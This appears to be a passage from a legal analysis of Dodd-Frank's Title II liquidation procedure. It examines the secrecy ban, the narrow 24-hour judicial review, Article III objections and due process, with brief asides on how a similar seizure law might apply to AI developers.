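The banned speech is also true, and it concerns what the government is doing in court. Merrill told Congress that a person could go to prison "for disclosing the truth about a civil case brought against you by the government". The Supreme Court strongly protects such speech. In *Landmark Communications v. Virginia* (1978), it overturned a newspaper's conviction for accurately reporting a confidential inquiry into a judge's conduct. The Court left open whether a state could punish insiders who leaked such information, so the decision helps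 journalists more than a firm's directors.

Defenders of the ban can accept all of this and still argue that disclosure could start a run before the judge rules. Few judges would deny that preventing a financial panic is a compelling interest.

The government would have a harder time showing that it needs a ban this broad. Congress could have set an end date, allowed confidential talks with rescuers, or let the judge decide in each case who had to stay silent and for how long. It could also have adopted the House bill's post-seizure review, which, as Merrill argues, needs no gag rule.

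The U.S. Treasury's *Orderly Liquidation Authority and Bankruptcy Reform* (2018) gives this argument some official support. It describes the 24-hour review as "truncated" and recommends that Congress consider replacing it with a fuller review after the receiver is appointed. Alternatively, Congress could keep the hearing before the seizure and let the appeals court decide the case afresh, which would still require secrecy. Congress has adopted neither change. GAO's *Financial Company Bankruptcies* (2025) found no significant revision of the Orderly Liquidation Authority since 2020.

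### Grand juries, sealed warrants and national security letters

American law has many secret proceedings, so secrecy alone can't make the ban unconstitutional. Merrill still calls the ban "unprecedented" because, he says, other secret proceedings either have the parties' consent or lead only to preliminary decisions that a later proceeding can reverse. Under Title II, appointing a receiver is the last thing a court does before the firm is liquidated.

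Grand juries fit his description well. A federal grand jury meets in secret to decide whether to charge someone with a crime, but a charge leads to a public case in which the defendant can contest it. Federal rules require jurors, prosecutors and court staff to keep the proceedings secret, but leave witnesses free to talk about their own testimony. In *Butterworth v. Smith* (1990), the Supreme Court ruled that Florida, which had barred witnesses from ever disclosing their testimony, could not stop a reporter from revealing his own after the grand jury had finished. A firm facing a Title II petition has at least as much at stake as a grand jury witness but less freedom to speak.

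A judge can also issue a search warrant in secret, but the person searched usually finds out when the police arrive and can then tell anyone. A warrant for someone's data at an internet company is a closer comparison, because a judge can forbid the company to reveal the warrant. The judge must first find reason to believe that disclosure would cause a specific harm, such as the destruction of evidence.

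In 2023 the District of Columbia Circuit, which would hear a Title II appeal, upheld a nondisclosure order that barred Twitter for 180 days from revealing a warrant for data from Donald Trump's account. The court found that the order satisfied strict scrutiny and upheld a $350,000 fine against Twitter for handing over the data late. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in October 2024. The decision helps the government, because Twitter had to keep silent for months and a Title II case needs silence for only a day or two. But a judge had approved the Twitter order on the facts of one investigation, and the order had an end date.

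National security letters are the strongest counterexample to Merrill's argument. The Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI) uses them to demand customer records from phone companies, internet firms and banks without first going to a judge, and it usually forbids the recipient to reveal the letter. These gag orders fall outside Merrill's two categories because the recipient hasn't consented and often no public case follows, so "unprecedented" is a little too strong. However, the recipient of a letter is handing over someone else's records, while Title II silences the firm that is itself facing liquidation.

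Courts have mostly upheld the gag orders attached to these letters, but only after changes to the law:

- In 2008 the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court in New York, ruled in *Doe v. Mukasey* that the government must go to court itself if a recipient objects, and must show a good reason to expect harm. It struck down a rule that had made judges treat an official's word as conclusive.
- In 2015 Congress wrote similar protections into the USA FREEDOM Act and required the FBI to review periodically whether each gag was still necessary.
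- In 2017 the Ninth Circuit, which covers the western states, applied strict scrutiny to the amended law and upheld it. It relied partly on the need for officials to justify each gag individually.
- In 2023 the Ninth Circuit also let the government stop Twitter from publishing exact figures on the national security demands it had received. The Supreme Court declined to review that decision in January 2024.

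These results would help the government, since judges have repeatedly upheld long gags under a demanding test, but the reasoning is less helpful. Officials who want to keep a letter secret must certify a danger in the particular case, and the recipient can make them defend the gag before a judge. An express exception also lets the recipient consult a lawyer. Title II has none of these protections, and its defenders would have to argue that this is acceptable because the ban matters only briefly in practice.

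### The firm that thinks it is a political enemy

Merrill notes that bank officers usually know when a receivership is coming and have no interest in announcing it, because doing so would bring on the run they fear. On this view, the ban on disclosure places almost no burden on the failing firm and mainly deters leaks by other people.

But the reply applies only to firms that agree they are failing. Merrill and his co-author, Margaret Merrill, give the example of a firm that believes the government has targeted it as a political enemy. Suppose its chief executive has criticized the President, and the Secretary then declares the firm in danger of default. The directors, who think the accounts show a healthy company, would want to tell the press, members of Congress and their shareholders that the President is abusing his power. Each of those conversations could be a crime until the takeover,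 after which the FDIC would be running the firm.

At the sealed hearing, the directors could accuse the Secretary of acting out of spite, but the judge could not reject the petition for that reason alone. The accusation would help them there only if it showed that one of the two reviewable findings was arbitrary. Public pressure might be the firm's best defense, but the ban on disclosure prevents it during the only hours when it could work.

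The government's interest is just as strong in this example, so the example doesn't settle the matter. Even a healthy bank may not survive the news that the Treasury considers it insolvent. If the directors went public with a justified complaint, lenders might still withdraw their funding and make the Secretary's false claim true. A court would have to choose between allowing speech that could destroy the firm and silencing people who may be exposing a serious abuse.

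The statute doesn't require the government to show that secrecy is needed in each case. In *Globe Newspaper v. Superior Court* (1982), the Supreme Court struck down a Massachusetts rule that closed the courtroom whenever an underage victim of a sex crime testified. The Court agreed that protecting children was a compelling interest but held that a judge had to decide in each case whether closure was necessary. The decision concerned public access to criminal trials, so it doesn't control a civil case about a bank. Its reasoning still carries over fairly well, because Congress also took a good reason for secrecy in most cases and made secrecy compulsory in all of them.

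The government could answer that every petition already includes a judgment about the particular firm. The Secretary must find that the firm's failure would seriously harm financial stability, and the government could argue that a petition against such a firm should stay secret. That is reasonable for the first day, but it doesn't justify silencing the firm after the takeover or after a failed petition. Also, no judge reviews the Secretary's finding on stability.

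To uphold the ban, a court could read it as ending once the receivership becomes public or the Secretary drops the petition. The Second Circuit upheld part of the law on national security letters by reading it narrowly in a similar way. With that limit, a court would probably uphold the ban against an employee who leaked the petition to a hedge fund, but prosecuting a director who had publicly accused the President of acting out of revenge would be much harder to defend.

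The usual reply about directors would be weak if Congress copied the ban into a law on AI developers. (This too is an inference from Title II rather than a published proposal.) A profitable developer accused of endangering national security has no depositors to frighten, and its directors might well want to argue their case in public. The government would need a different reason for secrecy, such as the risk that someone would copy or delete the company's models before officials arrived. That risk largely disappears once officials control the computers, so it could justify a short ban before the seizure but not a lasting one.

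## What the judge may review, and the Article III objection

The judge who receives a Title II petition may review only two of the Treasury Secretary's seven findings: that the firm is a financial company, and that it is in default or in danger of default. The judge decides only whether each finding was arbitrary and capricious, and can't refuse the petition because seizure seems unwise or because a private buyer is waiting.

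No court reviews the other five findings, and Title II gives the firm no hearing on them inside the Treasury either. Merrill accepts that some of them, such as the effect of a bankruptcy on financial stability, are best left to officials. But the judge cannot even check whether a regulator has issued the debt conversion order.

The firm can probably still argue that Title II itself is unconstitutional. The Supreme Court won't read a statute as barring constitutional claims unless Congress has clearly said so, and Merrill finds nothing in Title II close to such a statement. The judge would have to resolve the claim within the same 24 hours.

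### What arbitrary-and-capricious review involves

The standard comes from the Administrative Procedure Act (APA), the 1946 law that governs how federal agencies make decisions and how courts review them. Under *Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v. State Farm* (1983), the leading Supreme Court decision, an agency must examine the relevant data and explain how the facts led to its choice. A court will normally set the decision aside if the agency:

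- relied on factors that Congress did not want it to consider
- ignored an important part of the problem
- gave an explanation that contradicts the evidence
- reached a result too implausible to put down to expertise or a difference of opinion

Suppose a firm owes $500 billion. The Treasury values its assets at $480 billion, and the firm's accountants value them at $520 billion. A judge who found the accountants more convincing would still have to uphold the Secretary's finding if the Treasury had used a defensible method and explained it. The judge could reject the finding if Treasury staff had overlooked a $30 billion portfolio. Even then the Secretary might win, because a firm has to meet only one of the four tests of default, and the firm might also be running out of cash.

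Courts usually judge an agency's decision on the evidence the agency had at the time. Under Title II, the Secretary compiles that evidence without input from the firm. The firm may oppose the petition at the hearing, but Congress didn't specify whether the judge may consider new evidence there, and the hearing would be close to useless if the judge could not.

The Senate's first bill used the "substantial evidence" test. Replacing it may have weakened review less than it seems, because the District of Columbia Circuit, which would hear any appeal, held in a 1984 Federal Reserve case that the two tests require the same amount of factual support.

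Firms can win under this standard. In 2016 Judge Rosemary Collyer, of the district court that would hear a Title II petition, overturned the Financial Stability Oversight Council's designation of the insurer MetLife. According to Insurance Journal's *Judge Calls FSOC Review of MetLife ‘Fatally Flawed;’ Government Vows Appeal* (2016), she called the process "fatally flawed" because the Council had not followed its own guidelines or analyzed how vulnerable MetLife was to financial distress.

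But MetLife had time to build its case. It sued on 13 January 2015 and won on 30 March 2016 (U.S. Chamber of Commerce, *MetLife, Inc. v. Financial Stability Oversight Council*). To win, its lawyers had to compare the Council's reasoning with guidance the Council had issued years earlier (Collyer, 2016, *MetLife, Inc. v. Financial Stability Oversight Council*). A firm facing a Title II petition would have to find a similar flaw in about a day.

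### The missing words

The APA requires courts to set aside decisions that are "arbitrary, capricious, an abuse of discretion, or otherwise not in accordance with law". Title II includes only "arbitrary and capricious". A government lawyer could argue that Congress left out the rest on purpose, so that the judge could not correct the Secretary's legal mistakes. Under that argument, if the Secretary misread the definition of a financial company, for example, the judge could ask only whether the Secretary had explained that interpretation sensibly.

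Merrill thinks this interpretation would very likely be unconstitutional. Due process requires at least that officials take property according to law, and under this interpretation nobody outside the executive branch could check whether they had done so.

A court could avoid the problem by holding that a decision based on a legal mistake is arbitrary. The MetLife case offers some precedent. Congress used the same shortened phrase for court review of the Council's designations, and Collyer still decided a legal question, holding that the Council had to consider what designation would cost the company. Another judge wouldn't have to follow her, but the missing words probably don't matter much.

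### Loper Bright and the definition of a financial company

For forty years courts generally accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute. The Supreme Court ended this practice, known as *Chevron* deference, in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), and judges must now decide for themselves what a statute means. The change should help a firm that denies being a financial company. Such a dispute is realistic, because in the MetLife case the Financial Stability Oversight Council had to defend its finding that MetLife was predominantly engaged in financial activities.

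The government could answer that *Loper Bright* interpreted the APA, which tells courts to "decide all relevant questions of law", while Title II has its own, narrower review clause. This answer looks weak because the Court also relied on the traditional role of judges under Article III.

A better argument for the government is that Congress delegated part of the definition. Under *Loper Bright*, Congress may let an agency define a term or fill in details, and the court then checks only that the agency stayed within its authority and reasoned properly. The U.S. Code requires the FDIC to write the rules for the 85% revenue test and relies on the Federal Reserve Board to determine which activities are financial. The judge would probably have to accept a reasonable FDIC rule on how to count revenue, but could stop the FDIC from lowering the threshold to 80%, because Congress itself set the 85%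 minimum.

*Loper Bright* would help a firm much less if it denied being in danger of default. The test in the U.S. Code is whether losses are "likely" and whether the firm has any "reasonable prospect" of avoiding them, and wording like this usually leaves officials some room for judgment. Most of the dispute would be about the firm's accounts, and *Loper Bright* doesn't affect how judges review those.

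### An appeal that cannot stop the takeover

On appeal, the District of Columbia Circuit and the Supreme Court may consider only the same two findings, under the same standard. Neither court has a deadline, but both would have to rely on whatever evidence and argument the two sides could present in one day.

The ban on halting the takeover covers "any stay or injunction pending appeal". If this meant higher courts could never undo a receivership, they could only give an opinion on whether the judge had been right. Federal courts have refused to give advisory opinions since 1793, when the Supreme Court's justices declined to answer President Washington's questions about treaties.

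Merrill avoids this result by stressing the word "pending". On his reading, no court may halt the receivership during the appeal, but the appeals court can set it aside at the end. He compares this to the review of ordinary bank receiverships. A court would almost certainly agree, since otherwise the appeal would have no purpose.

Another clause bars courts from any action to "restrain or affect" the receiver's powers except as Title II provides, and that exception should cover the appeal.

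### The argument that Congress is borrowing the court's authority

Merrill argues that Title II makes an Article III court act in a nonjudicial way. An order leading to a firm's liquidation presupposes that all seven findings are sound, but the judge may review only two of them, deferentially and within one day. The public would see that a federal judge had approved the seizure, although the Treasury had made almost all of the decision. In Merrill's view, Congress is using the court's prestige to make an executive decision look independent. Scott (2012), in *Dodd-Frank*, also objects that the procedure gives an official "unprecedented power and discretion".

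Government lawyers had raised a similar worry about the Senate's first bill, which would have used a panel of bankruptcy judges. The Justice Department's *Constitutional Concerns Presented by Proposed Orderly Liquidation Authority Panel* (2010), a letter to the Treasury dated 19 April, warned that the panel would draw on the courts' reputation for impartiality although its members lacked life tenure. The lawyers suggested that Congress either put the panel under the supervision of an Article III court or use Article III judges instead. They also doubted that a court could hear the case of a firm that had agreed to the receivership, because the two sides would have no dispute to decide.

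The Shelby-Dodd amendment moved the cases to an Article III court 16 days later. Under the final law, the Secretary files no petition if the firm's board consents. The letter may therefore explain why the Senate changed the court, though nobody has shown that senators acted on it. It doesn't explain why they wanted any court to act before the seizure.

The Justice Department expressly left open whether 24 hours was too short, noting that the Supreme Court had left a similar question open in *Miller v. French* (2000). The Court there upheld a law that suspends court orders on prison conditions if a judge takes too long to rule on a request to end them. *Miller* is probably the closest precedent for Title II's automatic grant, and it helps the government. But the judge in a prison case has at least 30 days and can still rule after the suspension begins, whereas the district court can no longer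 decide a Title II petition once it has been granted automatically.

### The precedents for the objection

Merrill admits there is little precedent for his argument. His oldest example is *Hayburn's Case* (1792). Congress had asked federal courts to decide whether wounded veterans deserved pensions, but it let the Secretary of War and Congress revise the results. Several judges refused to decide the claims in their judicial capacity, because their judgments would have been only advice.

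The comparison is imperfect because in 1792 the executive could overrule the judges, whereas under Title II the Secretary decides first and cannot overrule a judge who rejects the petition. But the Secretary can refile as often as necessary, so a rejection is not really final either.

Merrill also cites Justice William O. Douglas's dissent in *United Steelworkers v. United States* (1959). During a national steel strike, the government had asked a court to order the strikers back to work under a law that allowed such orders if a strike endangered national health or safety. Douglas warned against making the judiciary "a rubber stamp for the President".

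Douglas was alone in dissent. The other justices thought the law did leave the courts a real question to decide, and they upheld the order because the evidence showed that the strike endangered national safety. According to Merrill, they disagreed with Douglas about what the law meant, not about whether a law that made courts rubber stamps would be unconstitutional.

The 1959 case may be more useful for a law on AI developers than for Title II, because it also concerned a danger to the nation. (This comparison is an inference, not part of a published proposal.) The case would support a law that let the judge examine the evidence of danger, but offer little support for one that required the judge to accept the government's word.

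*Gutierrez de Martinez v. Lamagno* (1995) gives the objection better support than a lone dissent. The Attorney General had certified that a federal drug agent was on duty when he caused a car accident in Colombia. The certificate ended the agent's personal liability, and the government argued that no court could review it. The Supreme Court held, five to four, that courts could. The majority did not want to make judges "petty functionaries" who had to enter an official's decision as their own judgment without being able to check it.

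The Court was only interpreting a statute in *Lamagno*, so the case doesn't prove that Congress lacks the power to do this, but it does show that judges dislike the role and will look for a reading of the law that avoids it.

### The replies

The government's broadest reply is that Congress didn't have to involve a court at all. Courts distinguish "private rights", such as a contract claim between two companies, from "public rights", which concern the government's dealings with people under its regulatory laws. Congress may leave many disputes about public rights to an agency. Merrill himself thinks Title II seizures belong in this category. The government would argue that if an agency could make the whole decision, limited review by a judge can only help the firm.

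This reply doesn't fully answer Merrill. Congress may be free to leave the courts out, but that doesn't mean it can involve a judge and then prevent the judge from acting as one. A firm may also be worse off with a weak review beforehand than under the House bill, which offered no review beforehand but a full one later.

The government can also point out that courts often enforce decisions they have not fully reviewed. In *Yakus v. United States* (1944), a Boston meat dealer was tried for selling beef above the wartime price limit. The trial court could not consider whether the limit was lawful because Congress had reserved that question for the Emergency Court of Appeals. The Supreme Court upheld this arrangement 6–3, even though the emergency court could not suspend a price limit while considering a challenge.

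*Yakus* is good authority for Title II's ban on stays and for letting a judge decide only part of a case. But the meat dealer could have challenged the price limit in the Emergency Court, which could strike down limits that were arbitrary or unlawful. Under Title II, no court can review the other five findings. Justice Wiley Rutledge, dissenting in *Yakus*, made a point close to Merrill's. He thought Congress could withhold a case from the courts, but could not give them the case and then tell them to decide it without regard to the Constitution.

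Another reply is that the appeals courts have as much time as they need, so at least some judges can consider the case properly. Merrill answers that this doesn't help the district judge, and that the appeals courts can't review the other five findings either. He also considers whether the district judge could protect the court's dignity by refusing to rule and letting the petition succeed automatically. That would keep the judge's name off the decision, but the firm would lose its only review before the takeover.

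Defenders could also question whether the judge endorses all seven findings by issuing the order. The judge only authorizes the Secretary to appoint the receiver, and the order could mean only that two of the findings are not arbitrary. Similarly, a judge who issues a search warrant confirms that the police have probable cause, not that the search is a good idea. This weakens the complaint about the five unreviewed findings, but the complaint about time remains, because a judge may be unable to test even two findings properly in a day.

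The time limit is therefore the stronger part of the Article III objection. A judge who wanted to uphold the law could cite *Yakus* to support the narrow scope of review, but would have no precedent for giving a court only 24 hours to reach its final decision in a case this large.

### Horton's different argument

Brent Horton, a legal scholar, argued in a 2011 article that Title II violates Article III for another reason. As Merrill describes it, Horton's argument treats the appointment of a receiver as a matter of private right. It resembles the reasoning in *Northern Pipeline v. Marathon* (1982) and *Stern v. Marshall* (2011), where the Supreme Court held that Congress could not let bankruptcy judges, who lack life tenure, make final decisions on ordinary contract or tort claims.

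Horton's complaint is about power moving away from Article III courts, whereas Merrill's is about what happens to such a court when it receives the case. Merrill and his co-author reject Horton's argument for three reasons:

- A federal official starts the case, under federal law, to protect the public from a financial panic. That makes it a matter of public right.
- Congress did not move the decision away from an Article III court. The district court has to authorize the appointment.
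- A creditor who disagrees with the receiver about a claim can sue in a federal district court, which apparently considers the claim afresh.

The first reason has since become less secure. In *SEC v. Jarkesy* (2024), the Supreme Court held that the Securities and Exchange Commission could not impose fines for fraud through its own judges, and it described public rights as an exception that courts should apply narrowly. A firm could now argue more confidently that taking over a private company affects private rights. But the other two reasons don't depend on the distinction between public and private rights, and still seem enough to defeat Horton's argument.

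### Using the Administrative Procedure Act to review the other findings

Merrill suggests that the courts might save Title II by letting a firm seek review of the other five findings under the APA, which allows people to challenge a "final agency action for which there is no other adequate remedy in a court". The 24-hour limit would not apply to this review, but the judge could keep the case sealed and set a quick timetable.

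The firm would first have to show that the Secretary's decision was final. An action is final if it completes the agency's decision-making and has legal consequences. The government could argue that the consequences come from the judge's order, but the Secretary has the last word on the five findings that no judge reviews. Merrill thinks this makes the decision final, and he is probably right.

The harder problem is that the APA doesn't apply where another statute rules out review. Congress let the district court consider two findings and expressly limited appeals to the same two, which strongly implies that it wanted no review of the rest. Merrill would treat this as decisive if Title II were clearly constitutional. Because there is serious doubt that it is, he thinks a court would "strain mightily" to find that the APA still applies.

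That seems too hopeful. Courts can choose a reading that avoids a constitutional problem only if the text allows it, and the text here supports the opposite reading. The U.S. Code requires the Secretary to proceed after making the seven findings "notwithstanding any other provision of Federal or State law", and the APA is another federal law.

The APA also excludes from judicial review decisions that Congress has left to an agency's discretion. The finding on the debt conversion order would still be reviewable, because a judge can compare it with a document. The finding on financial stability might not be, though a firm would probably want to challenge it most. Even if the judge could review it, the APA's standard for such judgments is also "arbitrary and capricious", so the firm would gain time but the review would be no less deferential.

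It might not gain much time either. The 24-hour limit on the Secretary's petition would still apply, so the FDIC could take over before the judge reached the APA claim. The government would then argue that the judge could no longer restrain the receiver.

A firm would still have good reason to raise the APA in its response, since doing so takes little effort. Merrill worries that lawyers with less than a day to prepare might forget, and suggests that the judge could bring it up unprompted. Amending Title II to strengthen judicial review, as the Treasury Department proposed in 2018, would be more reliable.

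## Whether a one-day hearing satisfies due process

The Fifth Amendment forbids the federal government to deprive anyone of property "without due process of law". This usually means that owners must learn of the government's case and get a chance to answer it before they lose anything. In *United States v. 408 Peyton Road* (Black, 1998), the federal appeals court in Atlanta required notice and a hearing before the government executed a seizure warrant against real estate, even though officials chose not to take physical control of it. An emergency can justify acting before a hearing, but courts normally expect one soon afterwards.

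Title II gives a firm at most a day in court before the takeover, and it restricts what any court may examine later. The due process argument against it, which Merrill has set out in detail, has four premises:

1. Shareholders, creditors and directors hold property that the receivership takes away or endangers.
2. The government owes them a meaningful hearing before the loss or, in an emergency, promptly after it.
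3. One day is too short for a meaningful hearing.
4. Title II provides no adequate hearing later.

### Who loses property, and who gets notice

The property premise is easy to defend because shares and debts are property, and in *FDIC v. Mallen* (1988) the Supreme Court treated a bank president's job as property too. Directors lose their paid seats as soon as the receivership begins, but executives lose their jobs only if the FDIC finds them responsible for the firm's failure, so a court might call the executives' complaint premature.

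Creditors keep their claims after the seizure and can sue if the FDIC rejects them. Title II also promises them at least what they would have received in a bankruptcy liquidation. They object that a reorganization in bankruptcy might have paid more, and Merrill finds nothing in the statute that lets them argue this to a court.

Under Title II, only the firm gets notice of the petition, and telling shareholders or creditors about it is a crime. Ordinarily the government must write to everyone whose property a case will affect, if it can reasonably find their names and addresses.

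Defenders can answer that someone who sues a company doesn't normally have to notify each shareholder, because the board defends the case on their behalf. This answer is weaker under Title II, which legally protects directors who consent to receivership and so may lead a board to give up a case that its shareholders would want to fight.

Creditors get no advance notice of a Title II seizure, but they get no warning of an ordinary bankruptcy filing either. In bankruptcy, they can argue before the judge afterwards. The important question for creditors is therefore what Title II gives them after the seizure.

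The firm may get notice only minutes before the petition is filed. A bank usually has some warning, because regulators have often been raising concerns with its managers for months. Merrill doubts that other financial firms would get the same informal warning, and even banks don't always get it. He cites the legal scholar David Zaring's finding that regulators closed 21 banks in 2009 without prior notice.

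### What a firm can do in a day

Scott describes how the 24 hours might go. The Treasury files at the close of business, with a large set of documents that several agencies have prepared. By the next morning, the company has to read them, produce its own valuations of thousands of securities and present them at the hearing. The judge then has a few hours, until the time runs out at five o'clock, to review everything and write an opinion if the petition fails.

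Such assets are hard to value even without a deadline. Scott gives the example of a January 2008 dispute between AIG and Goldman Sachs over how much collateral AIG owed, which depended on the value of rarely traded securities. A firm that contested its insolvency could have hundreds of disputes like this.

Some cases would be simpler because a few documents might prove that the firm is in default, for example if it has already missed a large payment or someone has filed a bankruptcy petition against it. Merrill concedes that a judge might be able to decide such a case in a day. But a firm with so little to dispute would probably consent. Firms with a serious argument that they are solvent are the most likely to fight, and they need the most time.

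The government could also argue that deferential review takes less time because the judge doesn't have to decide whose valuation is right. That helps the judge more than the firm, whose lawyers still have to find the flaw in the Treasury's work. In *Miller v. French*, the Supreme Court left open how short a hearing can be before it violates due process.

The firm gets no hearing on the five findings that no judge reviews. Merrill compares this with *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), in which the Supreme Court held that officials could not stop a person's welfare payments without first letting the person contest the reasons. The comparison works for a factual finding, such as whether a regulator has issued the debt conversion order, but less well for a prediction about financial stability, because due process hearings mainly settle facts about a particular person or firm.

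### What remains after the takeover

An appeal does little to fix these problems, because the higher courts consider the same two findings on the same evidence while the receiver keeps working. Merrill suggests that a shareholder or creditor might instead argue after the takeover that the procedure was unconstitutional, using Rule 60(b) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, which lets a court set aside its own judgment. The 24-hour limit and the disclosure ban would not apply to this motion. But the motion would begin with the argument about procedure, and the FDIC could sell much of the firm before a judge considered whether it had been failing.

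The government would probably argue that the owners have lost only money, which it can repay with interest. The Tucker Act allows people to sue the United States when it takes their property for public use. Scott doubts that this would help a wrongly seized firm, because the act apparently doesn't cover damages for due process violations and the government could argue that Title II's own appeal process rules out other claims. Merrill is more hopeful about the Tucker Act, because courts don't assume that Congress has removed this remedy unless it says so clearly. But he thinks money is the wrong remedy for a firm that denies the government's authority to seize it, and that question should be decided before the firm is gone.

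The appeals court that would hear a Title II case has previously required a hearing after a seizure. In a criminal case, the government had seized about $1.5 million and frozen a company's assets, and the individual defendants said they could no longer pay for the lawyers they wanted. The D.C. Circuit (2008) held that they were entitled to a hearing. The Supreme Court narrowed this right in *Kaley v. United States* (2014), ruling that defendants could not use the hearing to contest a grand jury's finding of probable cause. But a grand jury had at least considered the evidence in *Kaley*, whereas under Title II nobody outside the executive branch and the bank regulators considers the other five findings.

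### Fahey v. Mallonee

The leading precedent for seizing a financial firm without a prior hearing is *Fahey v. Mallonee* (1947). On 20 May 1946 the Federal Home Loan Bank Administration took control of a California mortgage lender owned by its savers, the Long Beach Federal Savings and Loan Association. The agency gave no warning and held no hearing first. A conservator, Albert Ammann, took over assets of about $26 million. A conservator runs a firm to preserve it, whereas a receiver usually winds it up.

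The agency said it seized the association because it was operating unlawfully and unsafely under unfit managers, not because it was insolvent. According to the agency's later statement of charges, the president had withdrawn money without proper vouchers and a director had removed a $50,000 check while examiners were at work. The shareholders said that officials were retaliating because the association had objected to the closure of the regional Home Loan Bank in Los Angeles.

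According to a later appeals court opinion, *Home Loan Bank Board v. Mallonee* (Bone, 1952), the association asked for detailed charges on 24 May and received them five days later. It then asked for a hearing, which the agency set for 3 July in Los Angeles. The hearing never took place because the shareholders persuaded a judge to block it on 1 July. They argued that the agency could not judge its own conduct fairly and that publicity might restart a run that had already cost the association more than $6 million.

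A special three-judge court ruled for the shareholders that September. Barrett (2020), in *Ex parte Fahey (1947)*, explains that the judges objected mainly because the law set no standards for appointing a conservator. They ordered Ammann removed, but Justice Wiley Rutledge of the Supreme Court halted the order the day after they signed it, so Ammann stayed.

The U.S. Supreme Court reversed the decision in June 1947. In one paragraph on the lack of a prior hearing, Justice Robert Jackson called the seizure "drastic" but accepted it because regulators had long taken over banks this way, and because a bank could not keep its credit while officials investigated it in public. The agency's rules also gave the association 14 days to demand a hearing and provided for returning it to its managers if the agency discharged the conservator.

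Jackson also reasoned that the association owed its existence to a federal charter, which made it subject to the law that allowed the seizure. It therefore could not keep the charter while attacking one of the charter's main conditions. Justice William O. Douglas agreed only with the result, and Rutledge did not join the argument about the charter, although Barrett calls the decision unanimous.

*Fahey* supports seizing a firm without a prior hearing, but it is poor authority for Title II's limits on hearings after the seizure. Merrill stresses that the association could get a statement of the charges and a hearing soon after the seizure. But that hearing would have been less protective than he implies, because it was to take place more than six weeks after the takeover, before the agency that had ordered the takeover, and the Court declined to decide whether a judge could review the result.

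Later courts have followed *Fahey*. A federal appeals court (1980) rejected a due process claim by shareholders of a failed South Carolina bank, treating bank failure as one of the "extraordinary situations" that need no prior hearing. In *Haralson v. Federal Home Loan Bank Board* (1988), the D.C. Circuit upheld the appointment of a conservator under a law that allowed review only after the seizure. In *James Madison Limited v. Ludwig* (Tatel, 1996), the same court rejected a holding company's challenge to the seizure of its two banks.

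In both D.C. Circuit cases, the law allowed a lawsuit after the seizure, as *12 USC 203* does when a regulator puts a national bank under a conservator. These decisions leave little doubt that the government may seize a failing bank first and hold a hearing later, but they don't establish that a one-day sealed hearing before the seizure can replace the later one.

### The bargain that banks accept

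Later decisions have extended Jackson's point about the charter to deposit insurance. A bank accepts strict supervision and the risk of sudden seizure, and in return the government insures its depositors, who are then less likely to run. The government also has its own money at stake if the bank fails, which gives it a strong reason to act quickly.

Merrill thinks this argument fits other financial firms badly. Most have no federal charter, regulators watch them less closely than they watch banks, and the government doesn't insure their customers' money. The 2008 rescues arguably gave the largest firms an unwritten guarantee, but Congress passed Title II partly to end it.

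His objection is strongest for an insurance group or an investment fund. It is weaker for a bank holding company, which chooses to own an insured bank and submits to Federal Reserve supervision. Many of the most likely targets are bank holding companies, including Goldman Sachs and Morgan Stanley, which took that status in September 2008 when they needed the support that came with it.

Even for banks, accepting a government benefit may do little by itself to justify limited procedure. In *Cleveland Board of Education v. Loudermill* (1985), the Supreme Court held that a legislature that gives someone a protected job cannot also decide how little procedure is enough to take it away. If Congress could attach any procedure it liked to a benefit, due process would protect very few regulated businesses.

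A serious enough emergency can justify a sudden seizure even without any bargain. In *North American Cold Storage v. Chicago* (1908), the Supreme Court let city officials destroy poultry they considered rotten without a prior hearing, because the owner could sue afterwards. In *Chichakli v. Szubin* (2008), a court applied a similar rule to a man whose assets the Treasury had frozen, finding that procedure after the loss is enough in urgent circumstances. *Solving the Necessity Conundrum* describes comparable freezes of charities suspected of financing terrorism, which had no prior hearing before a judge and very limited rights of appeal later.

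No published proposal applies these cases to a frontier AI developer, but the cases suggest how courts might treat a seizure law. A developer has neither a bank charter nor deposit insurance, so the government would have to rely on the emergency itself as its justification. Congress could try licensing developers on the condition that they accept the possibility of seizure, but *Loudermill* would make that a risky substitute for a fair hearing. *Fahey* would help the government somewhat, because the agency in that case seized the association for dangerous conduct, not insolvency. But Jackson based his reasoning on the history of banking, and AI developers have no comparable history.

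### What one more sealed day would cost

Courts usually decide how much procedure is due with a test from *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976). The Supreme Court held there that officials could stop a man's disability benefits before a full hearing, partly because he could have one later. The test weighs three things:

- the private interest at stake
- the risk that the existing procedure will produce a mistake, and how much additional procedure would reduce it
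- the government's interest, including the burden of the additional procedure

Under Title II, the private interest is very large for shareholders, who may lose everything, and smaller for creditors. The risk of a mistake is high in a close case. But the government would argue that delay could cause a financial crisis, and that preventing one outweighs any single company's interests. Merrill, though he opposes the law, predicts that judges forced to choose between the two "will likely acquiesce in patent unfairness".

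The firm's best response is to narrow the question. Under *Mathews*, courts consider the value and burden of additional procedure, so a judge could ask what another 24 hours under seal would add. Merrill thinks this improves the firm's chances, although he admits that no court could answer the question meaningfully.

Suppose, for illustration, that a wrongful seizure would cost shareholders $20 billion and that an extra day would reduce the chance of one by two percentage points. The extra day would save them an expected $400 million. If a panic would cost the economy $1 trillion, the extra day would do more harm than good if it raised the chance of a panic by more than 0.04 percentage points, or one in 2,500. No judge could measure so small a change in risk, so the government may win even when the dispute is over a single extra day.

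The risk of allowing a second day also depends on when it falls. A firm whose lenders are leaving might not survive another weekday. But if the Treasury files on a Friday evening, the first 24 hours end on Saturday evening and a second day would end on Sunday evening, before US stock markets reopen. The main added danger would be a leak. Congress could have let the judge extend the hearing over a weekend, and it seems the government would have lost little by it.

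Merrill suggests that a judge could try to create this extra time by invoking the Constitution to pause the automatic grant for a few days while the papers stay sealed. But he acknowledges that the judge would then be rewriting the statute before deciding whether it was unconstitutional.

The government would also be better prepared. It can write its warnings of disaster and its answer to the due process argument long before it files, while the firm has only hours to reply. Merrill observes that the firm's challenge to the short hearing may fail because the hearing is so short.

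Title II also has academic defenders. Massman argues that it follows many familiar principles of bankruptcy and that most of its departures serve financial stability. Douglas Baird and Edward Morrison, in their 2011 article *Dodd-Frank for Bankruptcy Lawyers*, likewise stress how much it has in common with the Bankruptcy Code despite its unfamiliar terms. The similarity matters for creditors, whose claims process is much like the one in bankruptcy. It is less help to a firm that disputes the receivership itself, since the Bankruptcy Code gives a company far more than a day to contest a creditors' petition.

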